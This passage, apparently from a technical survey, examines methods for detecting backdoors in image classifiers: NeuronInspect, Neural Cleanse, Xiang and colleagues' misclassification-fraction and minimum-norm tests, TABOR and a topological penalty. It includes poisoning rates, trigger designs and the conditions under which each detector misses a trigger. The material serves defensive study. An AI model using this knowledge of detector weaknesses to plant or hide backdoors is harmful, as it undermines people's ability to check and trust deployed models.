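persistence = ‖T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(Mₖ)‖₁

The first feature is the L1 norm. In the second, ⊛ applies the Laplacian filter L at every position of the map. In the third, T sets values above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0, and ⊕ is the exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For all three, a lower value makes the class more suspicious.

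With two images, persistence is the number of pixels that only one of the maps marks. If both maps mark the same nine pixels, the result is 0, and if they mark nine pixels each with no overlap, it is 18. With more images the formula no longer measures agreement, because a chain of XORs gives 1 whenever an odd number of maps mark the pixel. Nine pixels marked in every map add 9 to the result with three images but 0 with four. A pixel marked in only two of four maps also adds 0, as if all four maps agreed on it. Huang and colleagues don't say how many images they used.

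For the first feature, Huang and colleagues confusingly use "sparseness" as a name for the map's L1 norm, and they flag classes where it is small. So when they write that the target class's map should be "least sparse", they mean that it should have the smallest L1 norm. The phrase would normally mean that the map highlights the most pixels, and so tends to have a large L1 norm. On their poster about the method, they call the target's map "sparse, centralized and unique", which fits the formula.

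A small L1 norm can also mean that the map is weak, as with the faint 6 by 6 block in the first section. The problem is worse here because gradients have no fixed scale, whereas mask values can't exceed 1. If a class's score changes only slightly with each pixel, its map has a small norm even if it spreads widely. The other two features don't correct this. Halving every value in a map also halves its Laplacian norm, and a map that never exceeds the threshold gets a persistence of 0, the best possible score.

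The combined score of a class is

score = λ(sp) · sparseness + λ(sm) · smoothness + λ(pe) · persistence

Huang and colleagues set the weights separately for each dataset, to 0.1, 1 and 1 on MNIST and to 1, 1 and 10 on GTSRB. Multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves the anomaly index unchanged, so the GTSRB weights are equivalent to 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The two settings therefore differ only in smoothness, which counts ten times as much on MNIST. The outlier test and its threshold of 2 are the same as in Neural Cleanse.

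### Results on digits and traffic signs

Huang and colleagues backdoored models by poisoning 1% of the training data, always with class 5 as the target on MNIST and class 20 on GTSRB. On MNIST, the clean model had an index of 1.77, not far below the threshold. The index was 3.64 with a one-pixel trigger, 6.67 with 2 by 2 pixels, 6.22 with 3 by 3 and 6.05 with 4 by 4. NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all four backdoored models.

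On GTSRB, NeuronInspect tested two trigger patterns, each in two corners and five sizes, and ran Neural Cleanse on the same models. Each cell in the table gives the index from NeuronInspect first, then the one from Neural Cleanse.

| Trigger size | Pattern 1, bottom right | Pattern 1, upper left | Pattern 2, bottom right | Pattern 2, upper left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 3.21 / 2.82 | 3.16 / 2.77 | 3.21 / 2.56 | 3.04 / 2.43 |
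| 8 by 8 | 4.03 / 2.97 | 3.82 / 2.86 | 3.99 / 2.66 | 3.75 / 2.59 |
| 10 by 10 | 3.88 / 2.73 | 4.02 / 2.88 | 3.79 / 2.35 | 3.92 / 2.11 |
| 12 by 12 | 3.69 / 2.44 | 3.78 / 2.32 | 3.67 / 2.14 | 3.80 / 1.77 |
| 14 by 14 | 3.54 / 1.89 | 3.64 / 1.79 | 3.56 / 1.57 | 3.66 / 1.42 |

The clean model had an index of 1.34 with NeuronInspect and 1.42 with Neural Cleanse. NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse flagged the target class in 13 of them, and in two of those it also flagged a wrong class. It flagged only wrong classes in two more models and nothing in the other five. All seven failures were with triggers of 12 by 12 or 14 by 14 pixels. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to Neural Cleanse's search, which has trouble reconstructing a large trigger because the patch covers the features of the sign.

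The indices also suggest that the score doesn't track the trigger's size. The trigger's area triples from 8 by 8 to 14 by 14 pixels, but the index falls by only 2% to 12%. The smallest trigger has the lowest index in each column, as it does on MNIST. If the target's map highlighted only the trigger, its L1 norm should be lowest for the smallest triggers, making them the easiest to detect.

An index near 3 is convincing only if the threshold is right. *Confidence Matters* (2022), which applies the same kind of index to a different statistic, sets the threshold at 3.5. At that threshold, NeuronInspect would miss all four models with a 6 by 6 trigger, and Neural Cleanse would miss all 20.

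Huang and colleagues also tested a translucent trigger that covered the whole image. NeuronInspect detected it with an index of 2.24, while Neural Cleanse missed it with 1.44. However, the two indices may be on different scales. Huang and colleagues define theirs by dividing by the median absolute deviation without the factor 1.4826, although they later mention a "normalized" index. If the results omit the factor, 2.24 corresponds to 1.51 on the scale used for Neural Cleanse, which is below the threshold. The lowest index in the GTSRB table, 3.04, would become 2.05, still just above the threshold.

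The gain in speed is clearer. On the same graphics processor, NeuronInspect took 54 seconds for the 43 classes of GTSRB, while Neural Cleanse took 557 seconds. On MNIST, NeuronInspect took 3.8 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 44.

### The ablation

Huang and colleagues ran the outlier test on GTSRB with one feature at a time to see what each contributes. They also replaced the XOR measure of persistence with two standard image-comparison measures, mean squared error and the structural similarity index (SSIM).

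| Version of the score | Anomaly index | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 4.03 | 20 |
| Sparseness alone | 1.73 | none |
| Smoothness alone | 1.36 | none |
| Persistence alone | 2.9 | 20, 26, 12 |
| Persistence by mean squared error | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
| Persistence by SSIM | 1.79 | none |

Both features that measure compactness miss the target class. Only persistence identifies it, but persistence also flags two wrong classes. This contradicts the claim by Huang and colleagues that each feature detects the target by itself in most cases. The detector therefore depends mainly on the trigger having a fixed position, and much less on its being small or in one piece.

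Smoothness does worst, with an index of 1.36, barely higher than the clean model's 1.34, although the clean model's figure comes from the combined score. One likely reason is that the Laplacian norm covers the whole map. An 8 by 8 trigger occupies 6% of a GTSRB image, so speckle in the other 94% can easily outweigh the trigger's contribution. A strong response to the trigger would even raise the norm by creating a steep edge around the patch.

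A weak feature can still help when combined with others. If the three features varied independently among the clean classes, the best possible weighting would give an index of about √(2.9² + 1.73² + 1.36²) = 3.6, and about 3.4 without smoothness, so smoothness would add only 0.2 or 0.3. But smoothness probably overlaps with sparseness, because both depend on the strength of the map. Huang and colleagues didn't test the score with only smoothness left out, which would have shown how much it contributes.

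The combined index of 4.03 matches the index for the 8 by 8 trigger of pattern 1 in the bottom right corner, so the whole ablation seems to come from one model. The combined index is also higher than the 3.6 that independent features would allow. With only 43 classes, the excess could be chance, or the weights may happen to suit that model.

### An independent test on CIFAR-10

The tests on MNIST and GTSRB covered 24 backdoored models with patch triggers but only two clean models, even fewer than in the tests of Neural Cleanse, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. The target class never changed within a dataset, so the results can't rule out that class 20 has an unusual map for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, though the clean model's low index makes this less likely. Huang and colleagues also don't report testing the weights on separate models after choosing them, and an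 inspector with a single suspect model has no known backdoor on which to tune the weights.

NeuronInspect did much worse when another group tested it. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested it against eight attacks, with ten backdoored models for each. The main dataset was CIFAR-10. The average index of the target class stayed below 2 for every attack, ranging from 0.41 to 1.28. The highest average was for the patch attack from *BadNets*, the kind that Huang and colleagues had used, but Neural Cleanse averaged 3.08 on the same attack. Neural Cleanse averaged above 2 for six of the eight attacks. NeuronInspect was still much faster, taking 46 seconds per model compared with about 1,800 for Neural Cleanse.

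This isn't an exact replication, because Pang and colleagues used other settings. They gave sparseness and smoothness a weight of 0.00001 each and persistence a weight of 1, and set the threshold for the maps to 0. The documentation of the public code, trojanvision's *model_inspection*, lists the same values as defaults. Relative to persistence, the sparseness and smoothness weights are 10,000 times smaller than those Huang and colleagues used on GTSRB. Different units could explain part of this gap, since a gradient is 255 times larger when brightness runs from 0 to 1 than when it runs from 0 to 255, while the XOR count stays the same. With a threshold of 0, every pixel with a positive value counts as marked, however small the value.

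The low indices may therefore be due to the settings as much as the method. But an inspector would have to make the same choice of settings. Persistence also dominates this version unless the gradients are very large, and it was the feature that identified the target in the original ablation.

Pang and colleagues also compared the saliency maps of 100 images with and without the trigger, in one backdoored and one clean model. In the backdoored model, adding the trigger changed the target class's map by 8.52% on their measure, and the original class's map by 0.63%. In the clean model, the changes were 0.12% and 0.08%. These results suggest that an inspector, who doesn't have images with the trigger, would miss its strong effect on the target class's map.

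A saliency map may not show the trigger, even when the trigger caused the prediction. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) found this by testing saliency methods on backdoored models, where the tester knows which pixels the map should highlight.

### Later work with saliency maps

In *TrojanInterpret*, Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues (2023) also judged whole models by their saliency maps, but did not measure compactness. They stamped random triggers on test images, computed the maps and trained a classifier on histograms of the map values from reference models. The networks came from a 2022 competition whose organisers had made the backdoors hard to detect. The average AUC was 0.84 for triggers blended into the whole image but only 0.57, close to chance, for patch triggers.

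A histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are, so a solid block and the same pixels scattered across the image have the same histogram. This may partly explain the poor result on patches. The figure for blended triggers is also uncertain, because Pilipenko and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.96 for the same task, which would require an AUC of at least 0.92 on an evenly split set of models.

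In *Rethinking Interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana compute a map for the model as a whole instead of for one image. They argue that maps tied to a single input are inherently prone to highlight the wrong features. In a case study, their maps of backdoored classifiers showed traces of the trigger.

Saliency maps can also help detect individual images that contain the trigger after a model is deployed. *MISA* (2021) uses them this way, and its tests include triggers that aren't patches. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes heatmaps that concentrate on the trigger when it is present.

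Newer detectors avoid slow trigger inversion in other ways. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. Its own detector, HTell, feeds random noise into the head of the network, the part that turns features into class scores, and compares how the classes respond. HTell needs no gradients or clean images, and because it never computes a map of the input, it doesn't rely on the trigger being compact.

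## Fixing the region in advance: the misclassification fraction test and its counterpart for image-wide triggers

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that works on nearly all images. A detector can also do the reverse, fixing a small region and measuring how many images a pattern inside it can send to another class. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach for visible triggers, such as a sticker or a pair of sunglasses. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a second detector, for triggers that are too faint to see and may cover the whole image. The group first presented both methods in 2019.

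### Two properties of visible triggers

The test for visible triggers relies on two properties. The first is spatial invariance, which means that if the trigger appeared in different places in the poisoned training images, the network responds to it almost anywhere in an image. Xiang and colleagues expect attackers to vary the position because an object has to look natural in each scene. A rainbow, for example, has to be in the sky. They trained nine models with triggers placed this way. For eight of them, they put the trigger at random positions in test images from the source class, and it worked on 84.0% to 99.3% of the images. The ninth trigger was a pair of sunglasses, which they fitted to each face by hand.

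The property depends on how the attacker trained the model. In a separate experiment, the trigger was a butterfly, always placed in the bottom left corner of the poisoned training images. It worked on 99.7% of test images when placed in that corner, but on only 47.8% when placed one row higher, 14.4% when placed one column to the right, and 4.1% when placed at random.

Spatial invariance is a problem for detectors that rely on the evidence staying in one place, as NeuronInspect does with its persistence feature. If a network responds to a butterfly anywhere in the image, there is little reason for its saliency maps to highlight the same pixels on every clean image. The test for visible triggers, by contrast, can fail when the network is not spatially invariant, because it searches only one region and the network may respond to the trigger only somewhere else. An inspector without the training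 data can't tell in advance whether a model is spatially invariant.

The second property is robustness, meaning a distorted or partial trigger is often enough to cause misclassification. Xiang and colleagues explain this by saying that the network relies on a few key features that take up less space than the whole trigger. They tested it by cropping each trigger around its centre to 64% and 36% of its original size. The table shows the percentage of source-class images classified as the target class with each version.

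| Dataset | Trigger | Source → target | Whole trigger | 64% crop | 36% crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | bug | cat → dog | 99.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | butterfly | deer → horse | 98.0 | 67.8 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | rainbow | airplane → bird | 96.4 | 96.0 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | bug and butterfly | frog → bird | 98.0 | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | gas tank | truck → automobile | 97.9 | 91.4 | 46.0 |
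| CIFAR-100 | marmot | road → bed | 92.0 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| Oxford-IIIT (pets) | tennis ball | chihuahua → Abyssinian | 84.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | bullet holes | 3 → 8 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 20.7 |
| PubFig | sunglasses | one public figure → another | 93.3 | 40.0 | 26.7 |

The larger crop worked on more than half of the images for seven of the nine triggers, but the smaller one did so for only four. Triggers therefore tend to keep working when cropped, but there are clear exceptions. The detector may still work when these crops fail, because it can search for the most effective pattern that fits in its region and doesn't have to use the middle of the trigger.

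### The maximum achievable misclassification fraction

The detector examines every ordered pair of a source class s and a target class t. For each pair it takes a square of width w at a fixed position and searches for the pattern v that maximises

Σ p(t | x with v in the square)

where the sum runs over the clean images x of class s that the model classifies correctly, and p is the probability the model gives to class t. It then computes

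ρ(s, t, w) = (images now classified as t) / (images used)

This is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. The search uses probabilities because a count of misclassified images has no useful gradient. Gradient descent may miss the best pattern, so the measured fraction is a lower bound on the true maximum.

The mask is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, so only the colours need to be optimised. This removes the weight λ of Neural Cleanse and the faint mask values that can stall its search.

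The detector repeats the search for several widths, averages the fractions for each pair and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. Suppose five widths give fractions of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 for one pair, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 for another. The averages are 0.78 and 0.24, so with a threshold of 0.7 the detector would flag the model because of the first pair.

The result depends on the widths chosen for the square. A square that is too small can't hold the features the network responds to. If the square is as large as the objects in the images, the search can produce an object of the target class, which would fool a clean model too. Xiang and colleagues used widths between 8% and 22% of the image width. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, this gives squares 3 to 7 pixels wide, or 0.9% to 4.8% of the area. For other datasets, they suggest setting the upper limit at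 the width where about half of the class pairs reach a modest misclassification fraction, such as 0.4.

### Results on visible triggers

Xiang and colleagues compared each of the nine backdoored models with a clean one trained for the same task. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups completely, and the pair with the highest average was always the attacker's source and target class. The square was in the top left corner of the image. When they repeated the test on the butterfly model with the square in each of the other three corners, the gap remained. The test also detected three further models in which the trigger worked on images from all nine other classes.

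Two of the triggers, the bullet holes and the bug with the butterfly, consisted of separate pieces, and the test still detected them. So the trigger doesn't have to be in one piece or in a stable position for the test to work, but a small region must be enough to activate the backdoor.

Nine clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The range of good thresholds also comes from the same models that the test classified, so it might be narrower or lie elsewhere for new models.

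Of the nine backdoors, Neural Cleanse detected only the butterfly and the tennis ball, although Xiang and colleagues tuned its λ for each model. They had expected it to do badly because every backdoor had a single source class. They didn't compare their test with the version of Neural Cleanse that searches each class pair separately, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The test applies the threshold directly to the fraction, without comparing classes. In principle, it should therefore still work when many classes have a backdoor, a case in which the anomaly index fails. However, a fixed threshold is sensitive to anything that raises the fractions of clean models. Having few clean images can raise them, because it is easier to find a pattern that causes five images to be misclassified than one that works on 200. On the CIFAR-10 model with the bug trigger, the gap was clear only with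 more than ten images per class. The fractions can also rise when two classes look alike, because a small pattern may be enough to cause misclassification without any backdoor. Xiang and colleagues leave a correction for similar classes to future work.

### The smallest additive perturbation

The second detector assumes that the attacker adds a faint pattern v to the image, without replacing any part of it. For each class pair, it looks for the solution to

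minimise ‖v‖ subject to: at least a fraction π of the images from class s go to class t when v is added

The norm is normally the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8. The constraint is a count, which has no useful gradient, so the program again follows the gradient of the average probability of class t. It starts from v = 0, takes small steps and stops when the fraction reaches π. The norm isn't penalized and stays fairly small only because the search starts at zero and ends early. The resulting norm may be larger than the true minimum, but detection only requires it to be much smaller for the attacked pair than for the others.

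The method assumes that the total change is small. It doesn't assume a shape or position for the pattern, which can change four pixels or the whole image.

For the statistical test, the program takes the reciprocal r = 1/‖v‖ for each pair, so a suspiciously small perturbation becomes a large value. It models the values of ordinary pairs with a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive numbers. With K classes and one target class, at most K − 1 pairs can be part of the backdoor, so the program leaves out the K − 1 largest values when fitting the distribution. Some of the omitted values may belong to ordinary pairs, so it treats the remaining values as only the lower part of the distribution. Fitting the distribution to all the values instead reduced the detection rate from at least 92% to about half in each group of backdoored models.

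If G(r) is the probability that an ordinary pair has a value of at most r, the p-value for the largest value is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

Here p is the probability that the largest of K(K − 1) ordinary values would be at least as high as the observed one, assuming the values are independent. The detector flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, so a value at the 99th percentile gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 0.60, and only a value above roughly the 99.94th percentile leads the detector to flag the model. The test accounts for the number of comparisons, which the fixed threshold of Neural Cleanse doesn't. However, the pairs aren't independent, because they share classes.

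If the model already confuses two classes, a smaller perturbation is enough to move images from one to the other, which could cause a false alarm. Xiang and colleagues propose a correction that extends the curve of misclassification against norm back to zero misclassification. This estimates how much perturbation would produce the existing confusion, and the program adds that amount to the norm. The correction doesn't help with similar classes that the model rarely confuses.

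### Results on faint triggers

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 models. Some triggers changed four pixels, while others brightened every second pixel by about 1.3 of 255 levels, in a chessboard pattern over the whole image. The table gives the number of correct results in each group, with Neural Cleanse at its default λ.

| Group | L2 norm | L1 norm | Neural Cleanse |
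|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 | 23 | 4 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Clean models | 25 | 25 | 21 |

On a backdoored model, the new method's result counted as correct only if both the source and target classes were right, while Neural Cleanse's result needed only the right target. Miller and colleagues also report the chessboard test with one source class, in which the detector flagged all 25 models and identified the target each time. In the two errors, the source class was wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted for one source class often works on others too, which they call "collateral damage", and that the wrongly named classes were strongly affected by it.

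For a chessboard trigger, the search recovered a chessboard pattern. For one of the four-pixel triggers, it mainly changed the area around a single trigger pixel, because this was the most effective way to reach the target class.

The test detected all 25 models backdoored with a stronger chessboard, even though that trigger's L2 norm of 1.2 was close to the average of 1.24 that ordinary class pairs needed. The search recovered chessboards with an average norm of only 0.10, because the networks had learned to respond to a much weaker version of the trigger than the attacker had used. As with Neural Cleanse, detection therefore depends on the weakest version of the trigger that still works.

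### What each detector finds with the other kind of trigger

The additive method failed on triggers that replace part of the image. One reason is that no single addition can reproduce a replacement on every image. Setting a pixel's brightness to 0.5 requires adding 0.3 if it was 0.2 but subtracting 0.4 if it was 0.9. Visible patches also involve large changes. Changing all three colour values by 0.5 in a 3 by 3 patch gives an L2 norm of 2.6, more than twice what ordinary pairs needed on average.

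*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) later reported the same weakness, with the minimum-norm method doing well on additive triggers but proving generally ineffective on patches and on patterns blended into the image. Adding the perturbation to the output of the network's first layer instead of the image can avoid this weakness. Xiang and colleagues found that this version also detected patch triggers and a chessboard that multiplied pixel values. On the four-pixel triggers, it detected 22 of 25, slightly worse than the original.

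There is less evidence about the reverse case, because the experiments with the fixed-region test all used visible triggers. A 7-by-7-pixel square covers less than 5% of a chessboard trigger on a CIFAR-10 image. But the search can make much stronger changes inside the square than the attacker made, and these might activate the backdoor anyway.

### The cost of testing every pair

Like the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse, both detectors need a search for every ordered pair of classes. The fixed-region test runs a separate search for each pair at each width, so five widths require 450 searches for ten classes and 49,500 for 100.

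With few classes, searching once per pair of source and target classes needn't be slower than searching once per target class. The minimum-norm detector took 698 seconds on average for the CIFAR-10 models with four-pixel triggers, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse. Each of its 90 searches used images from one class, while each of the ten searches in Neural Cleanse used images from nine, so running one step of every search processed the same total number of images in both methods.

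The difference appears when there are more classes. A search for one source-target pair needs enough images from the source class, whereas a search for one target class can pool images from all the other classes and needs very few from each. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) uses this pooling to detect faint triggers faster. It runs one search per target class and gradually gives more weight to the source classes that the perturbation moves most easily, so it doesn't have to assume that every class is a source. On a CIFAR-100 model, it needed one clean image per class and took less than three hours, while the pairwise method took several days.

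The same experiments show how much the pairwise method depends on clean images. With eight per class on CIFAR-10, it detected 21 of 30 models with an image-wide trigger and 8 of 30 with a small local trigger, and it wrongly flagged 3 of 10 clean models. L-RED made no errors on the same models.

### Choosing between them

To choose one of the two detectors, a defender must know whether the trigger replaces part of the image or adds a faint change to it, and they can't tell this from the finished model. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend running both, and describe the combination as a complete solution for triggers designed to escape human notice. That claim goes further than their evidence. A blended pattern neither fully replaces part of the image nor adds a fixed change to it. The comparison in *MM-BD* found the minimum-norm method weak on such patterns, but didn't include the fixed-region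 test. Running both detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm on a clean model, because either one can flag it.

The group's later detectors leave the defender less to guess. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) presents a detector that can work with either kind of trigger and uses a fixed threshold that applies even to models with two classes. MM-BD makes no assumption about the kind of trigger.

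## Penalising scattered patterns: TABOR and the topological prior

The size penalty in Neural Cleanse does not depend on how a patch's pixels are arranged. The search will therefore return isolated pixels rather than a solid block with the same L1 norm whenever the isolated pixels are even slightly better at pushing images towards the target class.

A scattered pattern may be adversarial noise, which exploits an ordinary weakness of the network. If noise gives a clean class a small norm, the detector may flag that class, or the target class may no longer stand out. If the search returns noise for the target class, the result gives little information about the trigger.

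Two detectors change the search to favour compact patches. TABOR adds a penalty for each kind of bad patch its developers had observed, and the topological prior of Hu and colleagues penalises every separate piece of the mask after the first.

### The four penalties in TABOR

The 2019 paper *TABOR* begins with searches on one clean and one backdoored classifier of traffic signs. Some of the resulting patches were far too large and others were scattered. Some were compact but covered the sign itself, and some contained the real trigger along with unnecessary pixels around it. TABOR adds four terms to the cross-entropy, one for each fault:

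| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | λ₁ · E(m) + λ₂ · E(δ′) | overly large patches |
| R₂ | λ₃ · s(m) + λ₄ · s(δ′) | scattered patches |
| R₃ | λ₅ · loss(y, (1 − m) · x) | patches that block the object |
| R₄ | λ₆ · loss(t, m · δ) | patches that overlay the trigger with extra pixels |

Here m is the mask, δ the pattern, x a clean image, y its true class and t the class being examined. E is the elastic net, which *TABOR* defines as the sum of the L1 and L2 norms. For the three example maps in the first section, E is 12 for both the block and the isolated pixels, and 10.5 for the faint 6 by 6 patch. The first term therefore doesn't distinguish a block from scattered pixels either.

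The quantity δ′ = (1 − m) · δ is the colour of the pattern where the mask lets the original image through. A white pixel (δ = 1) adds 0.5 to the L1 norm of δ′ at a mask value of 0.5, and nothing at a mask value of 1. For bright patterns, penalising this norm favours opaque pixels over half-transparent ones.

The second term measures scatter. It sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

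s(m) = Σ (m(i, j) − m(i, j+1))² + Σ (m(i, j) − m(i+1, j))²

This is 12 for the block and 36 for the isolated pixels. It is only 1.5 for the faint patch, because squaring makes weak edges contribute very little.

The third term blacks out the region under the mask and penalises the patch if the model no longer classifies the object correctly. This relies on *TABOR*'s assumption that the attacker uses only geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image. A sticker on a road sign, as in *BadNets*, avoids the penalty only if the model can still classify the sign correctly without the covered part.

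The fourth term penalises the patch if the model doesn't predict class t when given the patch alone on a black background. The idea comes from explanation methods that look for the smallest part of an image that preserves a prediction. But a patch that contains the trigger and some clutter can also avoid this penalty, so the size penalty is still needed to remove the clutter.

### A new score and a pruning step

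TABOR also replaces the L1 norm in the outlier test. For an image of d by d pixels, the 2019 score is

A = log(n / d²) + log(s / (d(d − 1))) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

where n is the number of pixels at which m · δ is above zero, and s is the scatter measure applied to the map of those pixels. The other three quantities are success rates. The first, a₁, is the share of images that the patch sends to class t. The second, a₂, is the model's accuracy after the patch's region has been cut out, and a₃ is the share of predictions of class t when the model sees only the patch. A low score is suspicious.

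On a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 4 by 4 block away from the border scores −8.29 if all three rates are 1, while sixteen isolated pixels score −6.90. Doubling the area, doubling the scatter or halving one of the success rates raises the score by 0.69. As written, the formula leaves out black pixels, because their δ is 0.

The 2020 conference version is much simpler. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, keep only the first penalty, R₁, in the search. They turn the fourth into a separate pruning step, which takes the stamped image x′ and looks for a second mask m̂ that minimises

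loss(t, x′ · m̂) + λ · E(m̂)

Pixels outside m̂ turn black, so the step keeps only what the model needs to predict class t. The score becomes

A = log((|m| − |m̂|) / d²) − log(a₁)

A class now looks suspicious if its patch works on most images and pruning removes little of it. Suppose that, on images of 32 by 32 pixels, pruning shrinks one patch from a norm of 100 to 90 and another from 60 to 20. If both work on every image, they score −4.63 and −3.24, and the larger patch is more suspicious because its score is lower. Guo and colleagues say the score makes no assumption about the trigger's size, shape or position. It still favours small patches indirectly, since a patch with a norm of 5 can't lose more than 5. Neither the new search nor the new score measures scatter directly.

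### The test on 112 networks

Guo and colleagues trained 112 networks on five datasets. The main comparison used one clean model and 20 backdoored ones per dataset, with triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. They tested Neural Cleanse, the new score applied to Neural Cleanse's patches, and the full TABOR method. In each of the table's middle columns, the first number counts the backdoored models in which the method flagged only the target class, and the second also includes those in which it flagged the target class along with others. The last column gives the average F1 score for the overlap between the restored and planted triggers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap.

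| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | With the new score | Full TABOR | Overlap, Neural Cleanse / TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 16 | 19 / 19 | 20 / 20 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| GTSRB | 1 / 5 | 11 / 11 | 15 / 20 | 0.45 / 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 2 / 2 | 15 / 15 | 16 / 20 | 0.11 / 0.42 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 / 16 | 19 / 19 | 20 / 20 | 0.19 / 0.26 |
| YouTube Face | 3 / 15 | 17 / 18 | 18 / 20 | 0.17 / 0.27 |
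| Total | 38 / 54 | 81 / 82 | 89 / 100 | |

Most of the improvement comes from the score, which raises the number of fully correct results from 38 to 81. The new search adds only eight more. It helps more with finding the target class at all, raising the number of models where this succeeds from 82 to 100. Neural Cleanse flagged two of the five clean models, while the other two methods flagged none.

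Higher overlap didn't mean better detection across datasets. TABOR made no mistakes on LFW, where the overlap was 0.26, but it flagged extra classes in a quarter of the GTSRB models, where the overlap was 0.64.

Neural Cleanse found the target class in only five of 20 models on GTSRB. It had done much better on that dataset in tests by Wang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, so part of TABOR's lead may come from how this group ran Neural Cleanse.

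A more faithful patch could still help with repair. After retraining with the restored triggers, the planted triggers on GTSRB worked on 1.5% of images with TABOR, compared with 45.8% when the new score was applied to patches from Neural Cleanse. But the 45.8% includes nine models in which that method missed the backdoor. If those kept their original success rate of 99.9%, the other eleven averaged 1.5%, the same as with TABOR. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 19% for the repaired models, against 5.8% with TABOR, so TABOR's better patches may have helped there.

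Like Neural Cleanse, TABOR restored only one trigger when a class had two. *TABOR* (2019) reports that using the restored trigger to repair the model and then searching again uncovered the second trigger on GTSRB but not on ImageNet.

### Six weights to choose

One objection to the 2019 version is that someone has to set six weights, λ₁ to λ₆. The experiments used different values for different datasets. For example, the weight on mask size was a thousand times larger on ImageNet than on GTSRB. An inspector has no known backdoor to tune these weights on, and the same is true of the weights in NeuronInspect.

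TABOR adjusts its penalty weights during the search, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts its single λ. It multiplies all six weights by the same factor when the patch works often enough and divides them by that factor otherwise. This sets the overall strength of the penalties but keeps the ratios between the weights that the user chose.

*TABOR* reports that small changes to the weights made almost no difference. The test covered every combination of two values per weight, a hundredfold apart, but used only one backdoored GTSRB model, so it doesn't show how often poorly chosen weights would cause false alarms on clean models. The 2020 version has fewer weights but needs a second optimisation, and restoring triggers takes two to three times as long as with Neural Cleanse. Guo and colleagues left testing each penalty separately to future work, so the results don't show how much penalising scatter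 contributes.

### Counting pieces as the threshold falls

Hu and colleagues penalise the number of connected pieces instead of the length of their edges. A plain count depends on the chosen threshold and gives the optimiser no gradient. They solve both problems with persistent homology, which tracks how the pieces change as the threshold falls from the highest mask value to the lowest.

A mask of five pixels in a row might have the values 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6. At each threshold, the mask consists of the pixels whose values are at or above it.

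| Threshold | Pixels in the mask | Pieces | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | the first piece appears |
| 0.7 | 1, 3 | 2 | a second piece appears |
| 0.6 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | a third piece appears |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | the second piece merges into the first |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | the third piece merges into the first |

The threshold at which a piece appears is its birth, and the threshold at which it merges into a piece with a higher peak is its death. The difference is its persistence, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for the second piece and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the third. Pieces with low persistence are minor bumps in the mask, while those with high persistence are clearly separate.

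The topological loss adds up the squared persistence of every piece except the most persistent one:

L(topo) = Σ (birth − death)²

In the example, this is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. Each birth and death is the mask value of a pixel, so the loss has a gradient. A descent step lowers the peak of each extra piece and raises the lowest point of the gap between it and its neighbour. With a step size of 0.1, the row becomes 0.9, 0.46, 0.64, 0.2 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.12. Repeated steps make the extra pieces disappear or join the main one.

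The loss is 0 for the solid block of nine pixels and 8 for the nine isolated ones. It is also 0 for a long thin line or a mask that covers the entire image, because connectedness implies nothing about size. A separate term limits the size:

R(m) = mean(m) + σ(x) + σ(y)

Here σ(x) and σ(y) are the horizontal and vertical standard deviations of the mask's position. They are small when the mask is concentrated in one place.

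### A trigger made of separate parts

Suppose a trigger consists of two blocks of 2 by 2 pixels with a gap between them. TABOR's scatter measure s is 16 for the two blocks and 12 for a single block of 2 by 4, so separation raises it by a third. The topological loss is 0 for the single block and 1 for the two blocks. Hu and colleagues give this loss a weight of 10, so the second block adds 10 to the total loss. The term that rewards a change of prediction is a probability, so it can't vary by more than 1. The spread term also rises with the distance between the parts. The search will therefore hardly ever settle on two opaque, separate blocks.

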